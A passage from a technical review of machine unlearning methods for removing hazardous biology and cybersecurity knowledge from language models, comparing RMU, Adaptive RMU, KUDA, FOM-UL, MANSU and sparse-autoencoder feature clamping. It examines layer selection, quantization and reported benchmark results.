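The retain loss stays the same. They tried $\beta$ at 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5. Training takes no more compute than with RMU, because the norms come from the frozen copy and need computing only once. A developer no longer has to search for a new $c$ at every layer, but still has to tune $\beta$ by hand.

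In the example above, the target is now 10 units long at the early layer and 150 at the late one. Adding it to the state gives a cosine similarity with $u$ of 0.98 in both cases. If the activations at some layer were all twice as long, both terms of the adaptive loss would be four times as large and their balance would not change. Any difference between layers that remains under Adaptive RMU therefore cannot come simply from a target that is too short for the state.

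On Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered accuracy below plain RMU's by the following amounts, which are presumably percentage points:

| Target layers | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| 11 to 31 | 15.6 | 9.6 |

Dang and colleagues summarize these as overall gains of 14.3 and 6.6, which are simple averages of the two rows. Weighting by the number of layers in each row gives 14.9 and 7.9.

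The gains at late layers still leave unlearning far from complete. If plain RMU left biology accuracy near its original 63.7% at layers 11 to 31, an average gain of 15.6 points lowers it to about 48%, which closes about 40% of the gap to random guessing. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives about half.

At layer 7, where plain RMU already worked, the comparison looks like this:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
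|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU, layer 7 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU, layer 7 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Adaptive RMU forgets more than RMU but also loses 1.8 more points on MMLU. Ordinary RMU with a larger $c$ might have done the same, since raising $c$ lowers both scores, so the table doesn't show that the adaptive rule gives a better trade-off at this layer. Li and colleagues reported 31.2% on biology with the same layer and coefficient, 2.4 points higher than the RMU row here, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between laboratories.

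Both methods remain in use as baselines, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

### A recommendation for middle layers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, reached different advice. They recommend pushing the activations of middle layers by default. Their evidence comes from gradients, the directions in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the unlearning loss and $\mathcal{R}$ the model's prediction error on some set of text. Their gradient effect, or G-effect, is the dot product

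$$e=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

A small training step moves the weights against $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, which changes the error by roughly $-e$ times the learning rate. For good unlearning, $e$ should be strongly negative on the forget set, where the error should rise, and zero or more on the retain set.

They trained Llama-2-7B to forget 5% of the TOFU authors in about 60 steps, using only RMU's forget loss, with the target at layer 11, 22 or 33 and $c$ at 0, 1 or 5. Training was notably unstable at layer 33. Layer 11 was usable, but its results varied more with $c$ than layer 22's did, and some settings worked against forgetting. Even at layer 22, training damaged retained knowledge about as much as it affected the forget set, much as gradient ascent does.

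The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues' shallowest target, layer 11, is outside the range where RMU worked in the Zephyr-7B sweep. They did not test layers 3 to 10, so their results can't show that layer 22 is better than layer 7.

The G-effect also depends on the scale of the activations. The gradient of a squared distance grows with the distance, so a layer with large activations tends to produce a large G-effect regardless of how much it contributes to the model's knowledge. Comparing the size of $e$ on the forget set with its size on the retain set, at a single layer, avoids this problem. RMU also did poorly at layer 22 by this comparison.

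For their benchmark, Wang and colleagues used RMU at layer 21 with $c=2$ on Llama-2-7B and at layer 9 with $c=4$ on the smaller Phi-1.5. On Llama-2-7B, with 5% of the authors to forget, extraction strength fell from 0.77 to 0.00 on the forget set and from 0.83 to 0.13 on the retain set. This is hard to explain if Llama-2-7B's activations grow with depth as Zephyr-7B's do, because a target of length 2 would then be far shorter than the activations at layer 21, and RMU should have failed.

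So a target shorter than the state does not always prevent forgetting. The retain loss is one plausible reason why the results differed. Wang and colleagues' benchmark kept the model's output probabilities close to the original's on retain text, whereas Dang and colleagues kept the activations themselves close to the original's, with a weight of 1200. With a weaker restraint, training can force a long state toward a short target and damage much else in the model. The models and forget sets also differed, and neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains a guess. But the rule that RMU fails once the norm exceeds $c$ probably holds only for training setups like the one in the Zephyr-7B sweep.

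### Layer differences after scaling

Dang and colleagues also ran Adaptive RMU at every target layer from 3 to 31 in three more models. Averaging their per-layer scores on hazardous biology gives:

| Model | Original | Layers 3–10 | Layers 11–21 | Layers 22–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 64.8 | 40.1 | 30.0 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 | 39.0 | 49.5 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 26.8 | 36.6 | 60.4 |

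The researchers see a clear trend in favor of early layers. The results for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B fit this trend, but in Yi-6B, targeting the middle layers produced the most forgetting. It also lowered Yi-6B's average MMLU score the most, to 53.0%, compared with 56.9% for the early layers and 60.0% for the original model.

Some middle layers match layer 7 on both forgetting and retention. In Mistral-7B, layer 17 gave accuracies of 27.4% on biology, 27.5% on cybersecurity and 56.7% on MMLU, compared with 26.3%, 26.3% and 55.7% at layer 7. In Yi-6B, layer 19 gave 27.1%, 24.3% and 56.7%, compared with 26.1%, 25.5% and 56.5%. Neither layer would have looked promising based only on the sweep with $c$ fixed at 6.5. Middle layers worked less well in Llama-3-8B, where biology accuracy stayed above 59% at every target from 10 to 14, dropped to about 35% at layers 17 and 18, and never came as low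 as the 27.8% at layer 6.

Many of the remaining differences are too erratic to reflect where knowledge is stored. In Yi-6B, biology accuracy was 26.1% with layer 7 as the target, 63.3% with layer 8 and 26.2% with layer 9. Neighboring targets share two of their three updated layers, and the sampling error on 1,273 questions is only about 1.4 points. The failure to unlearn at layer 8 looks like a single training run that went wrong. Repeating each run with several random vectors would show how common such failures are, but Dang and colleagues report one score per layer.

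The retain set matters at least as much as the layer, and a layer that works best with one retain set can be useless with another. When the biology and cybersecurity retain sets collected by Li and colleagues replaced Wikitext, Adaptive RMU nearly stopped working on Zephyr-7B. At layer 7, biology accuracy was 62.6%, barely below the original model's. Only layers 6 and 10 brought accuracy close to random guessing, and they also reduced MMLU to about 30%. The forget and retain texts share much of their vocabulary, so training pushed activations for similar words toward $u$ and then back again.

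Unlearning failed most consistently when it targeted one of the last ten layers. No target from 22 to 31 brought biology accuracy below 39% in any of the three models. High accuracy at these targets means that training did not push the activations close to $u$ on the test questions. If it had replaced the state at layer 28, for example, with something close to $u$, the model could not have answered, whichever layer the fact came from. The result therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is stored in earlier layers.

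One possible cause is too little training at the deepest layers. Adaptive RMU requires the longest output vectors there, and because each MLP receives a rescaled input, it must change its weights more to produce a longer output. Yet every layer was trained for the same 500 steps at the same learning rate. Another possible cause is that late layers learned to recognize the style of research papers, and their outputs on multiple-choice questions did not change.

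Scaling explains a good part of RMU's apparent preference for early layers, but not all of it. On Zephyr-7B, it accounts for roughly two-fifths to a half of the shortfall beyond layer 10. On Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, it brings at least one middle layer level with layer 7. Most of what remains unexplained is the failure of the final third of the model. A sweep that gave those layers more steps or a higher learning rate would show whether too little training is the cause. None of these experiments measured where the knowledge is stored, which causal tracing tries to do.

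## Choosing layers by causal tracing and by forget-to-retain scores

Causal tracing disrupts a model's answer, then restores one activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study how GPT models recall facts. Fang and colleagues use it to choose layers in KUDA, their unlearning method.

### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

In the clean run, the model processes a prompt normally, and the researcher saves its activations and the probability it gives to the first token of the correct answer. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, so the model no longer produces the correct answer. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back a single activation from the clean run, such as the MLP's output at one layer and one token. If the correct answer becomes more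 likely, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

Fang and colleagues average this rise over $B$ prompts of $T$ tokens each:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{\ell}_{m}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(P^{*}_{m,\ell,i}-P^{*}\big).$$

Here $P^*$ is the probability of the answer in the corrupted run, and $P^{*}_{m,\ell,i}$ is its probability after restoring component $m$ (MLP or attention) at layer $\ell$ and token $i$.

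In an example with invented probabilities, the prompt is "The capital of France is", treated as five tokens. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run. Restoring the layer-6 MLP output at "France" raises the corrupted-run probability to 0.35, restoring it at "is" raises it to 0.10, and restoring it at any of the other three tokens has no effect. Averaged over the five tokens, the causal effect of that MLP is $(0.30+0.05)/5=0.07$. Restoring the layer-6 attention output raises the probability only at "is", by 0.05, so the causal effect of attention at that layer is 0.01.

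A high score doesn't prove that the MLP stores the fact. The model computed the restored output from a clean prompt, so restoring it may only bring back the identity of the word "France", which the noise had hidden. This is most likely in early layers, where the activations still depend mainly on the word itself.

### How KUDA turns scores into layers

KUDA scores MLPs and attention separately, because a single score for a whole layer would mix the two. In Zephyr-7B, the MLP scores peak at layers 3 to 6, and attention dominates at layers 15 to 18.

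Fang and colleagues trace each model only once, on 1,000 general factual statements, because tracing takes two to three hours for most of their models. They justify this by showing that questions about Harry Potter and BBC news produce a similar pattern of MLP scores. But if very different facts all produce the same pattern, it can show at most which layers matter for factual answers in general, not where a model keeps its knowledge of hazardous biology.

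The selection rule then works as follows:

1. Take the ten layers with the highest MLP scores and sort them by depth.
2. Start at the sixth and place a window of four layers around it, from one layer before to two layers after.
3. Accept the window if at least three of its layers are among the top ten. Otherwise, repeat with the next layer on the list.

Suppose the top ten are layers 2 to 10 and layer 14. The sixth is layer 7, and its window, layers 6 to 9, is entirely on the list, so the rule accepts it. If the list were layers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 14, 15, 16 and 20, the first window would be layers 8 to 11. Only layer 9 in that window is on the list, so the rule would move on to layer 14 and accept layers 13 to 16.

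In each selected layer, KUDA changes only the matrix of value vectors. Its forget loss compares the running state $h$ at the last selected layer with the original state $h^0$:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(1-\cos(h,h^0))\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training turns the state away from its original direction. A second loss keeps the state in place on retain text, and a projection removes those parts of each weight update that would noticeably affect retain text. Since the forget loss depends only on direction, KUDA has no counterpart to the fixed target length that confused the comparison of layers for RMU. A long state at a deep layer still takes a larger change to turn, however, so training with equal steps may still favor early layers.

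### Layer comparisons on Zephyr-7B

Fang and colleagues tried several blocks of layers in Zephyr-7B, which has 32. They plot the scores without tabulating them, and describe these outcomes:

| Layers changed | Reason for the choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | Highest MLP effect | Poor forgetting and severe damage to general ability |
| Blocks within 4–9 | High MLP effect | Best balance, with minor differences between blocks |
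| 10–12 | High MLP effect, close to the attention zone | Severe damage to general ability |
| 12–15 | Middle of the model | Poor forgetting |
| 15–18 | High attention effect | Much worse balance than blocks with high MLP effect |
| 21–24 | Deep layers | Poor forgetting |

They also compared contiguous layers with scattered ones. Some scattered selections led to slightly more forgetting but often to a greater loss of general ability, and the researchers call the advantage of contiguous layers slight.

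A separate test, which does have tabulated scores, keeps KUDA's layers and also changes the matrix that determines what information attention copies from other tokens.

| Model | Weights changed | WMDP-Biology | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | MLP | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | MLP and attention | 41.4 | 27.9 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MLP | 29.2 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MLP and attention | 28.3 | 25.0 | 52.0 |
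| Qwen3-8B | MLP | 28.4 | 26.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP and attention | 27.5 | 25.9 | 45.8 |

Changing attention as well as the MLP lowered MMLU by 9 to 24 points and increased forgetting by at most one point. Some of the damage could come from using settings tuned for the MLP alone, but the loss is large and appears in all three models, which is good evidence for leaving attention unchanged. The comparison doesn't show whether tracing found the right layers, because both versions use the same ones.

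Comparing KUDA with RMU gives a rough idea of what tracing adds. The layers that RMU updates in Zephyr-7B, 5 to 7, were chosen by a plain search and lie within the range where KUDA succeeds. In Fang and colleagues' tests on this model, the two methods perform almost equally, with RMU scoring 29.2% on biology, 27.9% on cybersecurity and 56.9% on MMLU. KUDA performs much better than RMU on Qwen3-8B, where RMU scores 36.5% on biology and 60.0% on MMLU.

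Part of KUDA's lead comes from its loss and projection. Replacing RMU's loss and ordinary retain penalty with KUDA's loss and projection raised MMLU accuracy from 51.9% to 55.5% at similar forgetting, with benign biology and cybersecurity text as the retain set.

Tracing Zephyr-7B took 2 hours and 10 minutes. KUDA needs only one training pass on WMDP, and preparing the projection and running that pass took about 18 minutes. A developer could therefore try about seven blocks of layers directly in the time tracing takes, not counting the time to evaluate them.

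### The objection from model editing

Researchers had already questioned causal tracing in model editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and found that tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit. An edit could succeed at a layer far from where tracing located the fact.

KUDA's comparisons support this objection more than they weaken it. If tracing scores predicted where unlearning works, updating layers 3 to 6 should have worked best, but it removed little knowledge and did severe damage. The window rule avoids these layers by starting from the middle of the sorted list and moving deeper. Fang and colleagues say they based this rule on what they observed when they tried different positions, so the rule already depends on results from unlearning trials.

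The comparisons also can't separate a high MLP effect from depth. In Zephyr-7B, the layers with high MLP effect are nearly all early, so skipping the first few layers and taking the next few would give almost the same selection without tracing. Moving a block also changes which layer supplies the running state used to compute the loss. Layers 3–6 and 4–7 share three of their four layers, so a large difference between them would be hard to attribute to stored knowledge.

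A block that fails under KUDA's loss can evidently work under a different one, which also counts against excluding layers 15 to 18. Dang and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology in Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was fine-tuned, about as well when they targeted layer 17 as when they targeted layer 7.

A proper test would use models whose tracing scores peak at different depths and check whether the best layers for unlearning move with the peak. Comparing different facts within one model can't test this if they all produce the same tracing pattern, as Fang and colleagues report.

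### Forget-to-retain scores

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, choose layers without asking where a fact is stored. Their method, FOM-UL, looks for layers whose weights affect the forget set a lot and the retain set only a little. It gives each layer the score

$$\mathrm{Sig}(\ell)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_\ell}L_{\text{forget}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_\ell}L_{\text{retain}}\rVert+\varepsilon}.$$

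Here $\theta_\ell$ stands for the weights of layer $\ell$, both losses are the model's ordinary prediction error, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the forget and retain gradients have lengths 8 and 8 at layer 3, and 6 and 2 at layer 12. The scores are 1 and 3, so FOM-UL ranks layer 12 higher, even though the forget gradient is larger at layer 3.

Dividing by the retain gradient cancels the influence of activation size, but the score ignores the directions of the gradients. Layer 12 scores 3 whether its two gradients point the same way or are perpendicular. If they point the same way, every step that raises error on the forget set also raises it on the retain set, but if they are perpendicular, a small step along the forget gradient barely raises error on the retain set.

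Ranjan and colleagues compute the scores once, on small batches from the original model, and begin with the top-ranked layers. Training raises the error on forget answers, pushes the model's outputs on forget prompts away from the original ones, and lowers the error on retain answers. If the model still repeats too much of the forget set, they add the next layer on the list and continue.

The selected layers are mostly in the middle and late parts of the model. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Both columns measure word overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 10.

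| Layers changed | Memorization of forget set | Performance on retain set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Top 1 (late) | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Top 4 (middle to late) | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Top 8 (mostly middle to late) | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| 12 layers from all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| First 4 | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| FOM-UL's automatic selection | 1.24 | 2.90 |

The first four layers do badly, but random or hand-picked sets of middle and late layers would be a better control. Without them, the table is just as consistent with a simple rule to avoid the earliest layers.

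FOM-UL also did well against other methods. LUNAR, which trains one MLP matrix to steer activations toward states in which the model cannot answer, reached 1.28 on memorization but only 2.06 on the retain set. Two comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of layer choice. Limiting gradient ascent to FOM-UL's layers lowered memorization from 4.24 to 2.96 and raised retention from 2.07 to 2.42. For NPO, the same change lowered memorization from 2.06 to 1.58 and left retention almost unchanged.

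There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution:

- Training on the retain set alone lowered memorization from 5.80 to 2.28, so most of the drop occurs even without a forget loss.
- The forget questions come from TOFU's world facts, which TOFU itself uses to check what a model has kept.
- The original model has the same four scores on TOFU, BBC news, Harry Potter and a privacy benchmark called KnowUnDo. All seven unlearning methods also have the same average scores on the news as on Harry Potter. Such different texts are very unlikely to give identical results to two decimal places.

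Even if FOM-UL's results hold, they conflict with KUDA's, where early layers worked best and deep ones failed. One likely reason is that the two methods apply their losses at different places. FOM-UL's losses depend on the final output, which late layers can change directly. KUDA disrupts the hidden state and relies on later layers to turn that change into a wrong answer.

### Updates smaller than a quantization step

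Developers often store a finished model's weights at lower precision, which is called quantization. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so software rounds each weight to the nearest one. The range of weights that round to the same value is a bin. If unlearning moves a weight only within its bin, the stored weight is the same as before unlearning.

Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.01. If unlearning moves one weight from 0.0230 to 0.0236, rounding erases the change because both values become 0.02. If it moves another weight by the same amount, from 0.0247 to 0.0253, the rounded weight goes from 0.02 to 0.03, a change about 17 times larger.

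Rounding doesn't erase all small updates. If weights are spread evenly within their bins, 6% of updates of 0.0006 cross a boundary, and each of these becomes 0.01. The average change after rounding is $0.06\times0.01=0.0006$, the same as before. Rounding replaces a small change to every weight with a large change to a few, which may undo forgetting that depends on many weights changing together in a precise way.

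Quantization can certainly bring knowledge back. In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported that 4-bit storage could restore up to 83% of what a model had supposedly forgotten. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, blame the small size of the updates and estimate how far concentration can help. If training changes $n$ weights and may raise the retain error by at most $\epsilon$, the typical update can be no larger than

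$$|\Delta\theta|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{n\bar F}},$$

where $\bar F$ measures how sensitive the retain error is to the changed weights. For all 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, with $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\bar F=1$, the limit is about $2.2\times10^{-6}$. The narrowest bin is about $8.4\times10^{-4}$ wide, or 380 times as large. Changing only 3.2% of the weights raises the limit by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.032}=5.6$, which still leaves it almost 70 times too small. The updates could be as large as a bin only if training changed about 56,000 weights, far fewer than even one layer contains. On this argument, choosing a few layers helps only a little.

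The FOM-UL experiments had mixed results on whether concentration helps. The table shows memorization in Llama-3.2-1B. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy, SURE, which selects important weights and trains them at a high learning rate.

| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | Rise at 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 | 1.70 |
| NPO | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 | 1.62 |
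| SURE with NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 0.82 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 | 2.60 |
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 1.20 |

Quantization undoes less of the forgetting in FOM-UL than in the methods that change all the weights, but FOM-UL's memorization score still nearly doubles. At 4 bits, FOM-UL is level with SURE, and its retain score falls from 2.90 to 2.04. LUNAR's memorization score rises the most even though it trains only one matrix, so concentrating the updates isn't enough to preserve forgetting. Bin width doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Bins at 8 bits are about one-sixteenth as wide as at 4 bits, so far more updates should survive, yet FOM-UL's memorization score rises two-thirds as much at 8 bits as at 4 bits.

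Ranjan and colleagues also report that 5.6% of FOM-UL's updates are at least half a bin wide, against 0.7% for gradient ascent. They treat half a bin as the size needed to cross a boundary, but this is exact only for a weight in the middle of its bin. The percentages are also taken over very different numbers of weights. In a model with a billion weights, 0.7% is 7 million. FOM-UL trained only 7 million weights in the larger Llama-2-7B, and 5.6% of those is about 390,000. The paper also gives FOM-UL's median update as 1.18 half-bins, which would put more than half of its updates over the threshold, not 5.6%, unless the two figures cover different sets of weights.

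KUDA's forgetting persisted after quantization in all three models tested on WMDP. In Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy was 29.9% at both full precision and 8 bits, and 29.3% at 4 bits. Fang and colleagues did not quantize a version of KUDA that changes all layers, so these results don't show that selecting layers made the forgetting persist. Quantizing to 4 bits also lowered MMLU scores by 2.3 points in Zephyr-7B, 3.8 in Qwen3-8B and 7.7 in Llama-3.1-8B. A small drop on hazardous questions after quantization may therefore reflect a general loss of ability.

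### Circuit attribution and a minimum update size

Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, selects MLPs by circuit attribution and then deals with bin width directly. For attribution, it uses pairs of prompts that contain either the right answer to a hazardous question or a wrong answer of the same length. It moves the model's activations from those for the wrong answer to those for the right answer in five steps. At each step, it uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the model's preference for the right answer. It averages these estimates over 50 questions and ranks the MLPs by the total for their incoming connections.

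For hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B, the top five layers are 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29, followed by 15, 20, 16, 21 and 17. None of these falls in the 4 to 9 range that worked for KUDA in Zephyr-7B, which also has 32 layers. The models differ, and the two techniques also measure different things. Tracing tests which activations can restore the answer after the prompt is corrupted, while this attribution compares a right answer with a wrong one and may favor late layers because they act most directly on the output.

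MANSU trains the selected MLPs by gradient ascent, except for the 1% of their weights that matter most to the retain set, and penalizes changes to the model's outputs on MMLU questions. After training, it enlarges every weight change smaller than a bin to the width of a bin.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, including versions of MANSU with one part changed.

| Method | Biology, full precision | Biology, 4-bit | MMLU |
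|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | not tested | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent, all layers | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Gradient ascent, layers 14–16 | 54.7 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
| NPO, all layers | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| MANSU, random MLPs | 50.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| MANSU, lowest-ranked MLPs | 55.1 | 57.9 | 45.1 |
| MANSU, no minimum update | 51.3 | 50.5 | 47.1 |

The random control supports choosing MLPs by attribution. With the same number of MLPs chosen at random, the model forgot 7 points less and scored 10 points lower on MMLU. This result comes from only one random selection, though. All three altered versions also score between 45% and 47% on MMLU, whichever part is missing, which could mean the researchers tuned the settings only for the full method. MMLU is also a lenient test here, because MANSU trains on MMLU questions to preserve the model's outputs and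 picks its final checkpoint partly by MMLU score.

The evidence on quantization is weaker. Sadhu and colleagues argue that small updates spread over all the weights either vanish in rounding or barely affect the model, but NPO changes all the weights and comes close to MANSU on every measure in the table. They write that NPO forgets half as much as MANSU, but scores drop by 32.0 points with NPO and 33.3 with MANSU. MANSU without the minimum update also shows no recovery at 4 bits. Recovery does happen with some methods, though. SimNPO's cybersecurity score in Qwen3-8B rose by 13.3 points after quantization.

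MANSU's score dropped a further 4 points at 4 bits, which the researchers interpret as a sign that quantization strengthens forgetting. But they never quantized the original model, which might also have lost a few points. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the test had 300 questions, so a 4-point drop would be 12 questions.

It is also unclear what the minimum update does. The main text and algorithm enlarge small changes, but an appendix describes the opposite: setting those weights back to their original values. The formula for the size limit makes enlargement hard to believe. If 3.2% of the weights each moved by a full bin, the retain error would rise by about

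$$\tfrac12\times(2.6\times10^{8})\times(8.4\times10^{-4})^2\approx 90,$$

when the allowed rise was 0.02. A model damaged that badly could not score 57.3% on MMLU. Either the formula greatly overstates the harm from large updates, in which case the argument about bin widths loses much of its force, or the method discards most of the small changes instead of enlarging them.

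## Selecting sparse autoencoder features for hazardous biology

After choosing a layer, a researcher who wants to suppress SAE features has to pick the ten or twenty that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. A typical SAE has about 16,000 features at one layer. Most work on this problem uses WMDP's biology questions and two small Google models, the first-generation Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. The methods below edit activations at run time, whereas *CRISP* (2025) and *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) use selected features to change the weights.

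### Pushing one feature below zero

Farrell and colleagues began with one feature at layer 9 of the 18-layer Gemma 2B. The feature responds to text about evolution and natural selection. Its activation peaked at 10.9 on WMDP's hazardous papers and 2.6 on ordinary web text. They tested it on a question about why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The unedited model gave the right answer a probability above 99%.

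They then clamped the feature, which means setting its activation to a fixed value at every token where it is active.

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | The right answer loses probability to one of the wrong ones |
| About −20 | The wrong answer has a probability above 99% |

Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall at any value down to −30.

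Farrell and colleagues don't explain why setting the feature to zero failed. One likely reason is that other features also carry the information, so the model can still answer without this one. If the feature's direction has length 1, zeroing moves the running state by at most 10.9, and by much less at most tokens. Clamping to −20 removes the feature's contribution and then pushes the state in the opposite direction. This moves the state by more than 20 wherever the feature is active, to somewhere it would not normally be.

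The edited model also confidently chose a particular wrong answer, whereas a model that had never known the answer would guess and should be right in about 6 of the 24 possible orderings of the four options. The edit made the model fail in 19 of the 24 orderings. For other features and questions, the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24.

### Ranking features by how often they fire

To choose many features at once, Farrell and colleagues measured how often each feature in a layer 3 SAE for Gemma 2 2B was active. They discarded every feature active on more than 1% of Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by the share of the hazardous papers' tokens on which they were active, and clamped the top 10, 20 or 50.

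Clamping 10 features damaged the model's predictions on web text less than clamping 20 or 50 did for the same amount of forgetting. The number of features made no clear difference to accuracy on 300 MMLU questions about US history, geography, computer science and human aging. RMU caused a similar amount of forgetting and reduced accuracy on those questions less than clamping did, but it damaged predictions on web text more.

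They also tried ranking features by their effect on the answers. For each WMDP question, they used gradients to estimate how much each feature raised the score of the right option over the wrong ones. They clamped the top 20 features one at a time to see which changed the answer, and dropped those that harmed answers to unrelated questions. In Gemma 2B, this method had slightly fewer side effects than counting, but it selects features using WMDP's own test questions.

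Another experiment tested whether the selected features' own directions mattered. Whenever a selected feature became active, Farrell and colleagues clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this caused much less unlearning and more damage. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the features' own. In that model, at least, the selected features may have served only to detect biology text, and any large change to the activations would have disrupted the answer.

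### A stricter filter and a conditional clamp

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, kept the ranking by frequency but filtered more strictly. They discarded features active on more than 0.01% of tokens in their retain text, which was WMDP's collection of ordinary biology papers rather than Wikipedia. They used an SAE at layer 7 of the base version of Gemma 2 2B.

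The paper tests two ways of clamping. Clamp Prime raises the activation threshold for clamping a feature, so that very weak activations do not trigger the clamp. Its best version set five features to −300. Refusal Clamp sets one feature to −500 if any of ten other features exceeds 0.05. An automatic labeling system had linked the clamped feature to refusing requests.

| Gemma 2 2B, base version | WMDP-Biology, all questions | MMLU, four subjects |
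|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two columns into one score. For each test, they compute the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model keeps after unlearning, then multiply the MMLU share by one minus the WMDP share. Refusal Clamp scores highest, at 0.82, against 0.81 for RMU and 0.80 for Clamp Prime. But Refusal Clamp lost 12% of the model's above-chance accuracy on MMLU and RMU lost none, so a developer who needs to preserve general ability would choose RMU.

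The experiment provides little evidence on whether the raised threshold helps. The published settings for the best Clamp Prime model list an ordinary clamp that applies to any activation above zero. Refusal Clamp used a threshold, but it also changed the clamped feature.

The Refusal Clamp results are further evidence that the selected features act mainly as detectors. When Khoriaty and colleagues gave the model an adversarial prompt about one biology question, it wrote gibberish, although pushing a refusal feature far below zero should, if anything, make a model refuse less. The size of the push probably mattered more than the meaning of the feature.

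Even the strict filter kept features that cover ordinary medicine. The top five have labels about the coronavirus pandemic, viral RNA, viral infections, the spread of disease, and respiratory illness. The next five include one about cybersecurity threats and one about mental health during the pandemic. Automatic labels can be wrong, but if these are right, a model that breaks down whenever these features are active would be of little use to a doctor.

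### Frequency, squared activation and the forget-to-retain ratio

Counting how often a feature fires ignores how strongly it fires. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore average the square of each feature's activation $f_j$ over all tokens, and compare the forget set with the retain set:

$$F_j=\mathbb{E}_f\big[f_j^2\big],\qquad R_j=\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_j^2\big],\qquad \text{ratio}_j=\frac{F_j}{\max(R_j,\varepsilon)}.$$

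The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Here are three invented features, each with a constant activation whenever it is active:

| Feature | Hazardous papers | Wikipedia | $F$ | $R$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 20% of tokens, at 2 | 0.8% of tokens, at 2 | 0.80 | 0.032 | 25 |
| Virus genomes | 5% of tokens, at 10 | 0.5% of tokens, at 10 | 5.00 | 0.500 | 10 |
| Laboratory methods | 1% of tokens, at 6 | 0.1% of tokens, at 2 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 90 |

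For the disease feature, $F$ is $0.20\times2^2=0.80$. All three features pass Farrell and colleagues' 1% filter. The disease feature ranks first by how often it fires, the virus genomes feature by squared activation, and the laboratory methods feature by ratio.

Muhamed and colleagues filter features by the ratio, then rank those that remain by squared activation. In their main biology experiment, they kept the 5% of features with the highest ratios, about 800 of 16,000, and selected the 20 of these with the largest $F$. If the cutoff in the example were a ratio of 20, the filter would remove the virus genomes feature, which responds most strongly to the hazardous papers but also responds strongly to Wikipedia. Of the features left, disease would rank above laboratory methods.

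They justify squared activation with a simplified model in which the output changes in proportion to a feature's activation. Zeroing feature $j$ then changes the output distribution by an average of

$$\frac{\lVert u_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_j^2\big],$$

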